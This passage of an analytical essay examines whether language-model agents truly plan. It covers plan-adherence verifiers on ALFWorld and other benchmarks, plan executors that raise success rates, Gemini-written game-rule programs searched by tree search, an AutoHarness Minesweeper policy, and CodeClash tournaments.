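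A rule-based verifier checks whether the agent kept to the plan. It discards any text in the plan that does not describe an action, then looks for an action that matches each remaining step by type and target. The agent passes only if every step has a match and the matches occur in the plan's order. Extra actions in between are allowed. For example, one plan is to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent visits two countertops before it finds the mug, and still passes.

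| Share of runs that kept the plan's structure | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (using websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (using websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Oota and colleagues give a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, but the lowest figure in their table is 12.1%. They also find that agents follow longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, the rate was 37–50% for plans of four or five steps, 5–21% for six or seven steps, and almost zero for longer ones.

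Some of this decline comes from the test itself, because a single missing step fails the whole run. If an agent had an 80% chance of matching each step, however long the plan, it would pass 41% of the time with four steps and 21% with seven. That is enough to explain DeepSeek's fall from 36.7% to 21.4%, but not Gemma's from 49.6% to 4.8%. Gemma does seem to follow each step less reliably when the plan is longer.

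The verifier is also imprecise. On 100 ALFWorld runs, its agreement with two human judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35, which suggests that whether an agent has followed its plan is often a matter of opinion.

### When leaving the plan is the right decision

An agent that fails this test may have done nothing wrong. If the plan includes opening a drawer that turns out to be open already, skipping that step is sensible, but the run fails.

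The problem is most serious for sequential plans, which by definition the agent may revise as it learns more. In ALFWorld, DeepSeek chose this kind of plan for at least 107 of the 134 tasks, but the verifier still compared its actions with the original steps. The verifier could therefore count an agent as having abandoned its plan when it had replanned as it declared it would. Bratman and colleagues would regard reconsidering for a good reason as part of how plans work, not as a failure of commitment.

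One printed run shows both sensible and aimless departures from the plan. The task is to heat a tomato and throw it away, and the plan has one branch for a tomato in the fridge and another for a tomato on the countertop. The agent opens the fridge, then moves on to the countertop and takes a tomato there, which is sensible given the two branches. It then spends most of its remaining actions opening, closing and examining the microwave, and the printed record ends before the agent reaches the garbage can. Counting matched steps cannot separate the good decision from the bad one, because the count doesn't show whether the agent had learned something that made the old plan worse.

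### What raised success from 48% to 92%

Oota and colleagues also built an executor for each kind of plan. The plan controls the order of the steps, and the model only fills in their details. The paper's headline result is that these executors raised DeepSeek's success in ALFWorld from 0.48 to 0.92, but the full results suggest a different source for the gain.

| How DeepSeek-V4 worked in ALFWorld | Tasks solved |
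|---|---|
| ReAct without a plan | 44% |
| ReAct with a plan in the prompt | 48% |
| Three ReAct runs without a plan, with a judge choosing one | 53% |
| Predefined executor: follows a fixed plan without revising it | 56% |
| Sequential executor: revises the plan after each step | 63% |
| Executor for whichever kind of plan the model declared | 72% |
| Hierarchical executor: passes subgoals to separate workers | 84% |
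| Search executor: tries several plans, with a judge choosing one | 92% |

The predefined executor is the purest case of making an agent stick to its plan, and it scored only 8 percentage points higher than putting the plan in the prompt. It completed the whole plan in just 59% of tasks before running out of steps. The 92% result came from the search executor, which wrote about 3.3 plans per task, ran each one from a fresh start and had a judge pick the best result without knowing which runs had succeeded.

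Trying distinct plans with an executor helped well beyond what extra attempts alone would explain. Three independent ReAct runs solved only 53% of tasks when a judge chose between them, and 60% when a task counted as solved if any of the three succeeded. But the search executor found out what each plan would do by carrying it out, then discarded the failures, without having to predict the result. That works when the environment can be reset, but not when an agent has only one chance to send an email or order stock.

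The gains also varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified, the best executor raised DeepSeek's success from 36% to 44%. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek did about as well without any plan (5.8%) as with its best executor (5.7%).

The model's choice of method contributed little to its success. Oota and colleagues calculated that randomly shuffling DeepSeek's declared kinds of plan among the ALFWorld tasks would give an expected success rate of 74.5%, slightly higher than the 72.1% for its actual choices. The quality of the written plans, as scored by another model, was also almost unrelated to success. I therefore think most of the improvement comes from how the executors organise the work, and little from foresight in the plans.

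### Writing the rules of a game, then searching

A language model can also do its work before play begins. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a written description of a game's rules, along with records of five games, and had it write the rules as a Python program. The program had to list the legal moves in any position, compute the next position, recognise the end of the game and assign the rewards. They turned every recorded move into a test. When the program failed a test, they showed Gemini the error and had it revise the code, until the program passed every test or the budget ran out.

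For games with hidden information, Gemini also wrote a function that generates a possible hidden history, such as the cards dealt so far, that fits what the player has seen. During play, a standard tree search runs 1,000 simulations in the program Gemini wrote before each move, without calling the language model.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose its own moves, this system beat it in all five games with full information and did at least as well in four of the five with hidden information. Four of the ten games were invented for the study, so remembered strategy cannot explain the results. In the full-information games, the system also played about as well as the same search given the true rules. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the advantage in Connect Four, where the search won 29–1 against the language model that had written its rules.

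Gin rummy shows the limits of the method. After 500 calls to Gemini, the program still predicted only about three-quarters of test moves correctly, apparently because the scoring has so many stages. The system still beat Gemini overall, but mainly because Gemini often forfeited by failing to give a valid move.

Gemini describes how the game works, which doesn't require knowing how to play it well, though for two of the games it also wrote a function for evaluating positions. The system plans every move by search, and Gemini does none of the lookahead.

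### A Minesweeper program that does not look ahead

In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash write programs that choose the moves. They tested these programs on 16 one-player games, again without a language model during play. The programs' average reward was 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort and 0.707 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.2 did better in five games and the programs in three, but the programs' margins were larger.

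In Minesweeper, Flash's program scored 0.940, while Flash choosing its own moves scored 0.637. Each number on a Minesweeper board shows how many of the surrounding squares contain mines, and the player has to uncover all the safe squares. The program works through four rules:

1. If the board is untouched, uncover a square near the centre.
2. Compare each number with its surroundings. If a 2 has exactly two unknown neighbours and no identified mines, both neighbours are mines. If it already has two identified mines, its other neighbours are safe.
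3. Compare pairs of numbers. If one number needs one more mine among squares a and b, and another needs one more among a, b and c, then c is safe.
4. If no square is certainly safe, uncover the one with the lowest estimated risk. A square next to a number with one mine left among two unknown squares (50%) and a number with one left among four (25%) gets the average, 37.5%.

The program is a reactive policy, which infers quite well what is hidden now but never looks ahead to a later move. It picks at random between two equally risky squares, even when one of them, if safe, would settle the status of several others. A player who looked ahead would choose that square.

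A model could also write a program that searches. Lou and colleagues note that two-player games often require search because a player has to reason about the opponent, so they tested complete programs only in one-player games.

### Did the model plan what its program did?

There is a good case that a model can plan a program's behaviour even though the program plans nothing. Someone who sets up a monthly transfer to a savings account has planned next year's payments, though the bank's computer only reacts to the date. The transfers happen because the person foresaw the consequences of saving. Similarly, according to a comment in the Minesweeper program, starting near the centre will "maximize the initial revealed area". If Flash chose the rule for that reason, it planned the first move of every later game when it wrote the program, based on a single forecast.

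The model stops planning once it has written the program. The program is written for ten mines and would still use that number on a board with twenty, whereas a planner who was still present would notice the difference. This limits how well the plan copes with surprises, but it doesn't show that there was no plan. The person with the savings account had a plan too, though they may not have foreseen losing their job.

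A more serious objection is that Flash may have used little foresight in writing the program. Minesweeper is an old game whose deduction rules and first-move advice are easy to find, so Flash may have reproduced a strategy that other people worked out. The comment about the revealed area would then be a remembered justification, and no better evidence of foresight than a rationale written before a move.

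The program's far-sighted behaviour may also have come from trial and error. Lou and colleagues allowed up to 256 rounds of revision for each game and used about 89 on average. A version scored 0 if it made an illegal move and otherwise 0.5 + 0.5r, where r is the reward at the end of the game, from 0 to 1. The system chose which versions to revise partly by these scores. Repeated selection of this kind can produce far-sighted behaviour without anyone foreseeing it, much as reinforcement learning can. But Lou and colleagues also prompted Flash at each revision to reason about what had gone wrong and how to fix it, which encourages some foresight. We cannot tell from the published program how much each source contributed.

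*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) makes the process easier to observe. Eight language models wrote programs that competed in six games, including poker and a tank battle, in tournaments of 15 rounds. Between rounds, a model could study records of earlier rounds, test ideas and edit its program, but it could not intervene during play.

The models often skipped the steps that would have given them a sound forecast. Even the best ones invented reasons for their defeats and submitted changes without checking whether they helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the overall winner, won 71% of its rounds but less than a third of those right after a loss. Some drop is unavoidable, because a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong opponent, but the researchers also think the models fail to rethink strategies that aren't working.

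None of this shows that the models weren't planning. If a model wrongly believes that its tank loses because it turns too slowly, and rewrites the program to make it turn faster, the model is planning badly, but it is still planning, because its forecast shapes what the tank does next. The case for planning is weaker when a model changes the program without any expectation of what the change will do, but a win rate can't distinguish the two cases.

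Better information did not reliably produce better programs either. In one variant, three of the models could read the program their opponent had used in the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 99.3% of rounds, but its win rate fell by 1.8 percentage points. GPT-5 did so in only 12.8% of rounds, and its win rate rose by 7.8 points.
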